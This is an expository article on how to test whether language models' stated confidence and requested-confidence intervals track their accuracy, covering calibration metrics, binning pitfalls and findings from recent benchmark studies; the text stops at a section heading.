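# Measuring whether a language model's stated confidence tracks how often it is right, and whether its intervals widen when more confidence is asked for

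## What it means for stated confidence to carry information

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text how to continue text, which lets it answer questions. Its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. A user can ask the model for the probability that an answer is right, or for a range that probably contains the answer. *Stated confidence* covers both, whether expressed in numbers or in words such as "fairly sure". It carries information if seeing it helps someone better judge how likely the answer is to be right. A model will state its confidence on request whether or not it carries information, so only measurement can show whether it does, and the result depends on how the model is asked.

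*Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) includes the question of how many doses of the oral typhoid vaccine Ty21a a patient should take. The reference answer is 3. A tester can ask the model for both an answer and how sure it is. A typical prompt, from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), is: "provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer". The model might return "3, 95%". The 95% is its *reported confidence*, the probability it gives that its answer is correct.

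Or the tester can choose the confidence level and ask for a range: "Provide an interval that you are 90% sure contains the answer." The model might return "2 to 4". The 90% is the *requested confidence*, and the model can express its uncertainty only through the two bounds. The *interval width* is the upper bound minus the lower, in this case 2.

A single question provides very little evidence under either protocol. The range from 2 to 4 contains the true value, 3, but a range given at 50% confidence could also have contained it by luck. Testers therefore ask hundreds or thousands of questions and compute a *hit rate*, the share of answers that are correct or of intervals that contain the true value.

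Some tests use a mixed design. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called LifeEval, in which the tester gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. This reverses the requested-confidence test, because the tester fixes the width and the model reports the confidence.

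People act on a model's stated confidence, so it needs to carry information. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it opened with "I am certain it's", 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) argue that calibrated confidence helps users judge how much to trust a statement. They say this matters both for models that often produce falsehoods and for any model that makes statements whose truth nobody yet knows, such as economic forecasts. Low confidence can also send a question to a human expert or stop an automated system from acting.

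Average confidence is not enough for any of these uses. Across the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested, mean confidence in the favoured answer was 88%, but only 79% of the answers were correct. A user could tolerate nine points of overconfidence if the models gave lower confidence to their wrong answers, but if every answer came with 88% confidence, the user couldn't tell which to check.

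### Calibration, discrimination and width response

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. *Discrimination* is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. *Width response* is how much the model's interval for the same question widens when the requested confidence rises.

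A system can be perfectly calibrated even when its confidence is useless for picking out errors, though the two properties are easy to confuse. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) give an example in a footnote to *Just Ask for Calibration*: a system that guesses at random on two-option questions and says 50% every time. Their introduction says that a well-calibrated system's least confident predictions are the ones most likely to be wrong, which is true if its confidence varies.

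Extend that guesser a little and it lacks width response as well:

- On true-or-false questions it always reports 50%, and it gets half of them right.
- Asked for a range, it gives its best guess plus or minus 10%, whether the tester requests 60% or 95%.

A model's stated confidence can be calibrated even if it is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones and the model's ranges don't widen when more confidence is asked for. A model that only discriminates between right and wrong answers is also possible. It could report 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one while getting half the questions wrong. A third model might widen its ranges from plus or minus 1% to plus or minus 3% when asked for more confidence, but if its guesses are usually off by half, almost none of those ranges will contain the truth.

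A constant guesser can get a good calibration figure just by being right about the overall difficulty of the test. Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to attach a confidence to its answers to addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other arithmetic. They compared it with a baseline that gave every answer the same probability. On multiplication and division, the trained model's confidence differed from its hit rate by 19.0 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for the baseline. The baseline did well because these problems were about as hard for GPT-3 as the training problems, so the average from training was still close to the hit rate. On a set of problems that were much easier for GPT-3, the trained model did better, with an average gap of 16.4 points against the baseline's 31.1.

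For this reason, researchers usually report discrimination separately. Xiong and colleagues call the two tasks "orthogonal". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measure discrimination with a statistic they call "indifferent to calibration".

A model can be calibrated at every requested confidence level only if its intervals change with the level. If it gives the same interval at 60% and 95% for every question, its hit rate is the same at both levels and can match at most one of them. How much the intervals should widen depends on the shape of the uncertainty. For a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, a 50% interval extends 0.67 standard deviations to either side of the centre and a 95% interval extends 1.96, so the 95% interval should be nearly three times as wide. Variation in width between questions is a separate matter, because a model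 could give wide ranges for obscure quantities and narrow ones for familiar quantities while ignoring the requested level.

### What the tester gains by fixing the level

Xiong and colleagues found that the confidence values models reported mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, much as people talk about confidence. A model that follows this pattern will look calibrated on any set of questions where it is right about 90% of the time. The pattern is weaker in some later models. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues counted round figures in 100% of the answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, but in only 18% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which works through a problem at length before answering. A round number may still reflect an assessment of the answer, but a tester who sees a column of 95s cannot easily tell whether it does or is just a stock phrase.

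When the tester asks for a 95% interval, the confidence level is already in the prompt, so the model gets no credit for repeating it. The tester can also ask the same question at 60%, 80% and 95% and compare the widths of the three intervals. Since only the requested level changes, any systematic difference in width must be a response to it. The tester can't make this comparison when the model reports its own confidence, because the tester can then only observe the level.

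Bahaj and colleagues add that it makes sense to impose the confidence level as an instruction, because developers train language models to follow instructions but generally do not train them to introspect. This seems sound, but it makes the test depend on how well the model follows the instruction. A model might have a reasonable sense of its own uncertainty and still fail to give a wider range when asked for more confidence.

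The protocol also does not rule out every habit. A model could apply a fixed rule to every quantity, such as plus or minus 10% when the prompt asks for 60% confidence and plus or minus 30% when it asks for 95%. Its ranges would widen as expected, but they would not reflect what the model had learned about each quantity. Evaluators still need to measure hit rates and check that the ranges are not too wide to be useful.

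### Which kind of confidence interval

Papers in this field often call the model's range a "confidence interval", as *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) does, but the term doesn't have the meaning taught in statistics courses. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives the classical definition, which goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman: a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated samples, has a 95% chance of producing an interval that contains the true value. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular interval contains the true value.

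A procedure can capture the true value 50% of the time without justifying 50% confidence in any interval it produces. Suppose a procedure for estimating the mean of a continuous population draws two observations. If the first is larger than the second, it gives the interval that contains every real number; otherwise it gives an empty interval. It captures the mean half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But nobody who sees either interval should be 50% sure that it contains the mean, since the first certainly does and the second certainly does not.

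Testers ask a language model for the other kind of interval, a range that one can be 90% sure contains a single fixed quantity, such as a number of vaccine doses. There is no sample and no procedure with a guarantee. Bayesian statisticians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, call this range a *credible interval*. Morey and colleagues warn that the width of a classical interval need not reflect how precisely anyone knows the quantity, whereas a credible interval is supposed to be narrow when one knows a lot and wide when one does not. Testers can evaluate the model's range as if it expressed a belief, without deciding whether the model really has beliefs.

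Scoring the intervals does use long-run frequency, but differently from Neyman's definition, which repeats the sampling for one unknown quantity. The tester collects a model's 90% intervals for many different quantities and checks whether about nine in ten contain the true value. This hit rate depends on the questions as well as the model, so a good hit rate on general knowledge is weak evidence of a good one on company accounts.

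### Where the tests come from

Psychologists and decision theorists were asking people for such ranges long before language models existed. The classic study is Alpert and Raiffa's 1969 report, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. They used direct fractile assessment, in which a person names, for instance, the value that the unknown quantity has a 25% chance of falling below, and then the value it has a 75% chance of falling below. The range between the two should contain the truth half the time. Twice as many true values fell outside these ranges as inside, a hit rate of about a third, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). If the errors followed a normal distribution, the ranges would have needed to be about 1.56 times as wide, according to the post. Alpert and Raiffa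 doubted that telling people to widen their ranges would be enough, because the results varied so much between questions and individuals.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that researchers had all called overconfidence. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking you did better than others, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. With intervals, it means giving ranges too narrow for the confidence attached to them. Moore and Healy report that when researchers ask people for 90% ranges for quantities such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the truth less than half the time.

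They also found a fault in the most popular method, which asks for a probability of being right on each item. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone overestimates their performance on the item and is also overprecise about the fact. A single probability cannot separate the two errors. Interval questions measure overprecision more directly, which is another reason to use them.

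People may not widen their intervals when asked for more confidence. In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) ran five experiments and found that widths stayed much the same over a broad range of requested levels. People who had just given a "90%" range sometimes put their actual confidence in it at 50% or less. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, likewise found that the requested level had no effect on how confident people felt. At least some of the people whose intervals didn't widen could still give a sensible account of how unsure they were when asked afterwards.

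Work on language models began with reported confidence and related measures. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had models propose an answer and then judge it true or false, using the probability assigned to "True" as the model's confidence. They also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before seeing any particular answer. Both figures came from the model's internals rather than from text it wrote. The same year, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after an answer, as "61%" or "medium", and called this "verbalized probability". In 2023 Tian and colleagues showed that chat models could often state their confidence this way without special training. On three sets of factual questions, the confidence these models wrote was typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling their answers repeatedly.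 Xiong and colleagues then compared a range of prompts and sampling methods that need no access to a model's internals.

Bahaj and colleagues brought the requested-confidence test to language models in April 2025. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, numerical questions from finance, medicine and general knowledge at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%, and found that neither hit rates nor interval widths changed much with the level. That October, Epstein and colleagues asked for confidence levels as high as 99.8% on estimation problems such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania.

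## Checking reported confidence with hit rates by bin

To check a model's reported confidence, a tester sorts its answers into *confidence bins* by the confidence it gave and works out how often the answers in each bin are right. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, trace the idea to meteorologists of the early 1900s, who compared their probabilities with the weather that followed. The result also depends on choices made before the calculation, such as how to word the request and what to do with refusals.

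### Setting up the test

The questions need checkable answers and a spread of difficulty. If a model gets 980 of 1,000 questions right, the tester has only 20 wrong answers for checking whether its confidence drops when it is wrong. For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial puzzles, calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and things a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They kept the questions private so that models could not have been trained on them.

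The *Confidence Bench* prompt asks for "a probability that your answer is correct" from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. This makes the scale clear, but it may also lead models to repeat one of the example numbers. On the unknowable questions, models defaulted to 25% even when they guessed right far more often.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested other confidence scales on six models. After allowing for accuracy, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than the usual 0 to 100. A scale from 60 to 100, with 60 labelled as no confidence, did worse because the models kept giving numbers near the top. Unusual scales also make calibration harder to interpret. Dai and Wang stretch every scale to run from 0 to 1, which turns an 80 on the 60-to-100 scale into 0.5. A model that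 wrote 80 to mean an 80% chance would then look underconfident, so a plain probability is safer for checking calibration.

Even with a sensible scale, a model's reported confidence depends on the format used to ask for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 means they ranked the answers in the same order and 0 means no relation. This suggests that the formats don't measure the same thing. A calibration result therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and the tester should choose the wording before looking at any results.

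Asking a model for its confidence can make its answers less accurate. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested seven small models on trivia with two prompts. The models got most questions right when the prompt asked for a percentage. When the prompt told them to sort their confidence into ten classes without any reasoning, five of the seven fell below 5% accuracy. Testers should compare accuracy with and without the confidence request.

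One way to keep the confidence request from affecting the answer is to send it in a follow-up message, once the answer is fixed. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) explain in *CALIBER* that confidence given before answering estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, while confidence given afterwards estimates whether one particular answer is right. Confidence given beforehand therefore can't be used to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same question.

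In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, then asked for the answers in a separate prompt. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the gap between confidence and accuracy on expert-level physics was 43.4 points when both were requested together and 21.1 when they were requested separately. On high-school biology, where the gap was already small, it rose from 2.9 to 6.1 points. Because a single estimate covers all ten questions, it doesn't show which answers the model thinks are wrong. The method therefore suits checks of overall confidence, but not of whether a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

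### Refusals and grading

Some replies contain no usable answer or no usable number. Dropping them makes a model that refuses the hardest questions look better than it is. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead count each refusal as a randomly chosen answer with 25% confidence, but this credits the model with a well-calibrated guess that it never made. Unreadable replies were also unevenly spread in Cacioli's test, making up 18.8% of the cases where the answer was right and 10.1% of those where it was wrong. The tester can report the results both with and without unusable replies, along with how many there were.

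Automatic grading needs to be checked by hand. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 graded answers, and the checkers agreed with the program on 195. The other five were correct mathematical answers that the program had marked wrong because of their formatting. Such mistakes make a model look overconfident. If the grader marks 2 or 3% of correct answers wrong, nobody can confirm that the answers a model gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

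Converting percentages to fractions can also introduce errors. *Not One Belief* (2026) corrects an earlier file in which the software had divided confidences by 100 although they already ran from 0 to 1. This left the confidences near zero, so the calibration error came out at 0.582, close to the model's accuracy of 0.59, instead of the correct 0.50. A calibration error that nearly equals the accuracy is therefore worth checking.

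### Bins, sampling error and the plot

Dai and Wang found that models used only 15 to 28 different values on the 0-to-100 scale. With so few, the tester can usually give each value its own bin and merge only the rare ones. When there are many values, testers commonly cut the scale into ten or fifteen bins of equal width.

A bin's hit rate is an estimate, because other questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure. For a hit rate *h* from *n* independent questions, the standard error is

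√(*h* × (1 − *h*) / *n*)

and about twice that, in either direction, gives a 95% range. Suppose a model says 80% on 400 questions and gets 190 of them right, a hit rate of 47.5%. The standard error is √(0.475 × 0.525 / 400), or 2.5 points, so the hit rate is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Even the top of that range is far below 80%. With only 20 answers in the bin, the uncertainty would be about 22 points, and halving it would take four times as many questions.

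The formula fails when every answer in a small bin is right. For ten out of ten, it gives an error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range from 72% to 100%. If a tester puts 200 questions to a model three times, the error should be based on the 200 questions rather than the 600 replies, because replies to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

A *reliability plot*, or reliability diagram, shows each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its hit rate on the vertical. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence. A histogram underneath shows how many answers each bin holds.

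*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) uses consistency bands to judge whether a point is off the diagonal by more than chance. The bands come from a simulation that treats the stated confidences as exactly right. It randomly marks each answer right or wrong, with the probability of right equal to the stated confidence, and repeats this many times, making a new plot each time. A 90% band covers the middle 90% of the simulated hit rates at each confidence level. Chance would rarely put a point well outside this band.

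### Three scores and two models

Researchers usually condense the plot into one or more scores. These scores can conflict, as an example with two hypothetical models shows. Each model answers the same 1,000 questions and gets 700 right.

- Model A says 70% every time.
- Model B says 95% on 600 questions, of which it gets 510 (85%) right, and 80% on the other 400, of which it gets 190 (47.5%) right.

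*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and hit rate, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (*n*/*N*) × |*c* − *h*|

where *n* is the number of answers in the bin, *N* the total, *c* the bin's average confidence and *h* its hit rate. Model A has one bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. Model B's is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.19. It is important to average within the bin before taking the gap. Taking it answer by answer would give model A an error of 0.42, since each of its answers is either right or wrong and none is 70% right.

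The *Brier score* is the average over individual answers of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Model A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and Model B scores 0.2245, which is slightly worse. The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. ECE is not proper, because a model could bring it close to zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time, however well it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

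The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, but a little algebra separates them. In a bin where the model always says *c* and the hit rate is *h*, the average squared error is

*h*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *h*)*c*² = (*c* − *h*)² + *h*(1 − *h*)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is what would remain if the model had stated the hit rate exactly. Averaging over the bins and writing *H* for the overall accuracy gives

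Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- *Reliability* is the weighted average of (*c* − *h*)². Despite its name, lower is better.
- *Resolution* is the weighted average of (*h* − *H*)², so it is large when the bins have very different hit rates.
- *Uncertainty* is *H*(1 − *H*), which depends only on how many answers are right.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this split in 1973. For model B, reliability is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.325² = 0.048 and resolution is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.225² = 0.034. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. Model A's reliability penalty and resolution are both zero.

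The third score, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Model B's 700 right and 300 wrong answers make 210,000 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 107,100 of them, and 85,800 are ties, so model B's AUROC is (107,100 + 42,900) / 210,000, or about 0.71. Every pair is a tie for model A, so it scores 0.5.

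Model A scores better than model B on both ECE and the Brier score, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Model B's answers are far more likely to be right when it states 95% confidence than when it states 80%. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, and model B fails that test. The test is fair for a user who takes the percentages at face value, but a user who knew model B's record could read "95%" as 85% and "80%" as 47.5%. This *recalibration* lowers model B's Brier score to 0.176. Recalibrating model A would still leave all its answers with the same confidence.

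| | Model A | Model B | Model B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence given | 70% on all 1,000 | 95% on 600, 80% on 400 | 85% on 600, 47.5% on 400 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.2245 | 0.176 |
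| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The tester has to work out the corrected confidence labels on one set of questions and test them on another, because any model can reach an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on the questions used to correct it.

Real models produce the same disagreements. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports almost identical ECEs for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.234 and 0.235, but AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.812. GPT-4o's Brier score is also 0.234. A model that said 100% every time would have the same ECE and Brier score, because both would equal its error rate.

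Ghosh and colleagues compared two sources of confidence on the same 842 questions. One was labels that the models chose, which the researchers converted to probabilities, and the other was agreement among ten sampled answers. The labels had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The labels did well on ECE because their probabilities stayed close to the average accuracy.

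AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every one of them would leave it unchanged. It therefore can't be used to detect that a model is right only 85% of the time when it says "95%". Brier scores, where lower is better, are hard to compare between question sets because they depend partly on accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy could get 0.09 by saying 90% every time, while one with 70% accuracy would get 0.21 by always saying 70%. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses another version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all the answer options. That version runs from 0 to 2 and gives 0.75 for an even guess among four options, so its scores are not comparable with the ones here.

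### How the bins change the calibration error

Gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel when they run in opposite directions within the same bin. If a model reports 60% confidence on 500 questions and gets 80% of them right, then reports 80% on another 500 and gets 60% right, it is less accurate when it is more confident. ECE is 0.20 with a separate bin for each confidence value, but 0 with a single bin, because average confidence and accuracy are both 70%.

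If a model is overconfident in every bin, the gaps in different bins can't cancel each other out, so ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, however the tester draws the bins. For model B, that is 89% minus 70%, or 19 percentage points. This probably explains why the calibration errors in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* are the same to three decimal places with 10, 15 and 20 bins.

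Dai and Wang saw ECE change much more. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same answers and confidences gave an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. Round confidence values make the problem worse because they fall on bin boundaries. Answers at exactly 90% are grouped with the 80s or the 90s depending on the convention, and they may be a large share of a model's answers. Bins with equal numbers of answers need a rule for ties, since one common confidence value can fill several bins.

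Small bins add a different error, because chance moves each hit rate away from its true value and ECE counts deviations in either direction as miscalibration. With ten bins of 20 answers each and true hit rates around 70%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.08. Sun and colleagues offer a corrected estimate, with a confidence interval, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. They also found that the bootstrap, a common way to get error bars by resampling the data, gives intervals that are too narrow when the calibration error is small. A simple safeguard is to reuse the simulation behind the consistency bands to find the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same confidences.

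The choice of bins also affects how the Brier score splits into its three parts, though not the score itself. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the three parts add up exactly to the score only if each bin holds a single stated value. Otherwise, two more terms are needed to account for variation within the bins. But if every answer has its own confidence and its own bin, each hit rate is 0 or 1, so resolution is at its maximum regardless of what the model knows.

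Dimitriadis and colleagues use the data to set the bins. Their method starts with one bin per stated value, in order, and merges neighbours whenever the higher confidence has the lower hit rate, until hit rates no longer fall as confidence rises. This removes the need to choose the number of bins, which had drastically changed how ordinary plots looked for a set of rain forecasts from Niger, even between 9, 10 and 11 bins. But the method assumes that higher confidence never goes with a lower hit rate. It would merge the two groups of the backwards model above into one bin at 70%, hiding a problem that a plain table of stated values and hit rates would show.

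### Common faults and how to spot them

**Stated confidence clumped near the top of the scale**, which the histogram makes easy to see. In Dai and Wang's tests, the three most common confidence values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Cacioli's seven small models gave a confidence of 95% or more on an average of 92% of their answers. Their AUROCs still ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, but the few answers below the ceiling accounted for almost all of this separation between right and wrong answers.

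Cacioli proposes a screen to run before computing any calibration score. It rejects a model's confidence if the model reports fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of its reports fall on the same side of 50%. This catches models that report almost the same confidence every time, but it is too strict as a test of whether confidence is informative. Model B would fail both criteria because it uses only 80% and 95%, yet its answers at 95% are nearly twice as likely to be right as those at 80%. Comparing hit rates across the values a model uses is a better test.

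If a model gives 30% as its confidence only four times in 1,000 questions, the hit rate plotted for that bin may be far off by chance. ECE gives the bin little weight, but a reader looking at the plot may give it as much weight as a bin with 600 answers. Showing error bars and counts prevents this. Merging rarely used values also helps, as long as the tester sets the rule for merging beforehand.

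A model can have a low ECE just because its average confidence happens to match its average accuracy. Two signs of this are an AUROC near 0.5 and confidence that hardly changes when the questions get harder. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward for calibration. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not improve. When they moved it from one mathematics test to a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

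**Mixing datasets can raise AUROC even when confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers within any of them.** Suppose model B's 600 questions came from an easy trivia set and the other 400 from a hard mathematics set. The pooled AUROC would still be 0.71, but AUROC within each set would be 0.5 because the model gave every answer in that set the same confidence. Its confidence would only distinguish trivia from mathematics, which has some value for a user who asks about both but none for someone who asks only about mathematics. The tester can detect this by computing AUROC separately for each dataset, or by comparing right and wrong answers only when they come from the same dataset.

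Pooling results across subjects can also hide poor calibration. With the ordinary prompt, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o had a calibration error of 2.9 points on high-school biology and 48.5 on expert-level chemistry, so an average of the two would misrepresent its calibration on both.

### The constant-confidence baseline and the least to report

Model A is an example of a *constant-confidence baseline*. The tester constructs one by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the tested model's overall accuracy *H*. The baseline has an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of *H*(1 − *H*). If a model's Brier score is higher than that, its percentages, taken at face value, are less useful than one fixed number.

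The baseline for a Brier score has to match the model's accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare all fifteen of their models with 0.1875, the score of a random guesser who always states 25% confidence on four-option questions. Five models do worse. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, was right 67.3% of the time, so stating 67.3% confidence on every question would have given it 0.220. Its score of 0.191 is clearly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash also beats its own baseline, with 0.227 against 0.239. A model with 90% accuracy could easily beat 0.1875 by stating 90% confidence on every question.

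A constant baseline set to the model's accuracy on the test itself uses results that are known only after the test. A fairer baseline uses the model's accuracy on separate questions, as Lin and colleagues did in their arithmetic experiment.

A reader can judge a test of reported confidence only if the report gives at least:

- the exact prompt and scale, and whether the model gave its confidence before, with or after the answer
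- the number of questions from each source, the number of refusals and unreadable replies, how the tester treated them, and the result of a hand check of the grading
- every common confidence value with its count, hit rate and sampling error, as a table or a plot
- accuracy, average confidence, ECE with the binning rule, the Brier score with its three parts, and AUROC, with error ranges
- accuracy, average confidence and AUROC for each dataset or level of difficulty separately
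- the Brier score, ECE and AUROC of a constant-confidence baseline on the same questions

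## What tests of reported confidence have found

In most recent tests, models report higher confidence on average when they are right than when they are wrong, but the percentages they give are often far from their actual accuracy, usually too high. The size of the error depends on the model and the questions, and the evidence conflicts on whether reasoning before answering reduces it.

### Fifteen frontier models on the same 200 questions

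For *Confidence Bench*, published in July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. The researchers stress that Gemini, the most accurate model, was not the best calibrated. However, the two models effectively tied on the Brier score, because Opus leads only beyond the third decimal place and Gemini's score had a standard deviation of 0.012 between runs.

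The constant-confidence baseline, set to each model's own accuracy, separates the two models better.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
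| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Opus 4.6 improves on its constant score by 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 28%. Gemini's good score comes more from being right often, while Opus's comes more from giving lower confidence to answers that are more likely to be wrong. The volunteer improved on the constant score by half, but this was one person with internet access and a minute per question, so the result doesn't show how well people in general would do.

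Of the five models that scored worse than a random guesser, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still beat their constant scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly matched theirs, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, did much worse. Nearly all its confidence values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its hit rate hardly rose with its confidence.

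Small differences in this ranking mean little. The published error ranges cover variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is about 6 points either way for an accuracy of 76% on 200 questions.

### Too confident on hard questions, not confident enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues published a larger study, with a preregistered analysis plan, in May 2026. They tested eleven models on six sets of questions. Overall, the models were overconfident by nine points, but they were mostly underconfident on school-level science questions and reading comprehension. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got 94.8% of the reading questions right with an average confidence of 72.9%. GPT-4o was overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where it got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%.

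Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the *hard-easy effect*, and have documented it in people since the 1970s. It can occur without a bias towards overconfidence. Someone who reports 70% confidence on every question will look overconfident on a test where they get half the answers right, and underconfident on one where they get 90% right. The effect is milder when confidence responds to difficulty, but not enough.

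The effect is hard to study with ordinary question sets, because a logic puzzle differs from a science question in more than difficulty. LifeEval, which asks models to guess a person's age at death, keeps the task the same and varies only the person and the margin of error. The researchers can also calculate the true probability that a guess is right and compare it with the model's confidence. For example, if a model guesses 78 for a 25-year-old man, with a margin of five years, they can use US Social Security life tables to work out the chance that a man of that age will die between 73 and 83.

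With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, below the 92.0% chance that their guesses were right.

All eleven models guessed about equally well, but their confidence differed. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time, and ten of the models came within four points of that. Claude Haiku 3 reported an average confidence of 79.8% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported 53.1%, although their guesses were almost equally good.

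Michael and colleagues also measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, defining difficulty as one minus the success rate of the best possible guess. The slope is 0 if confidence falls as much as the chance of success does, and 1 if confidence stays the same, since every point lost in the chance of success then becomes a point of overconfidence. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, 0.604 for GPT-4o and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1.

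Whether a test is hard depends on the model taking it. On the same logic puzzles that GPT-4o did poorly on, OpenAI's o3 got 96.5% right and was underconfident, with a stated confidence of 81.5%. These results cover 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a readable form.

### Small models that nearly always report the maximum

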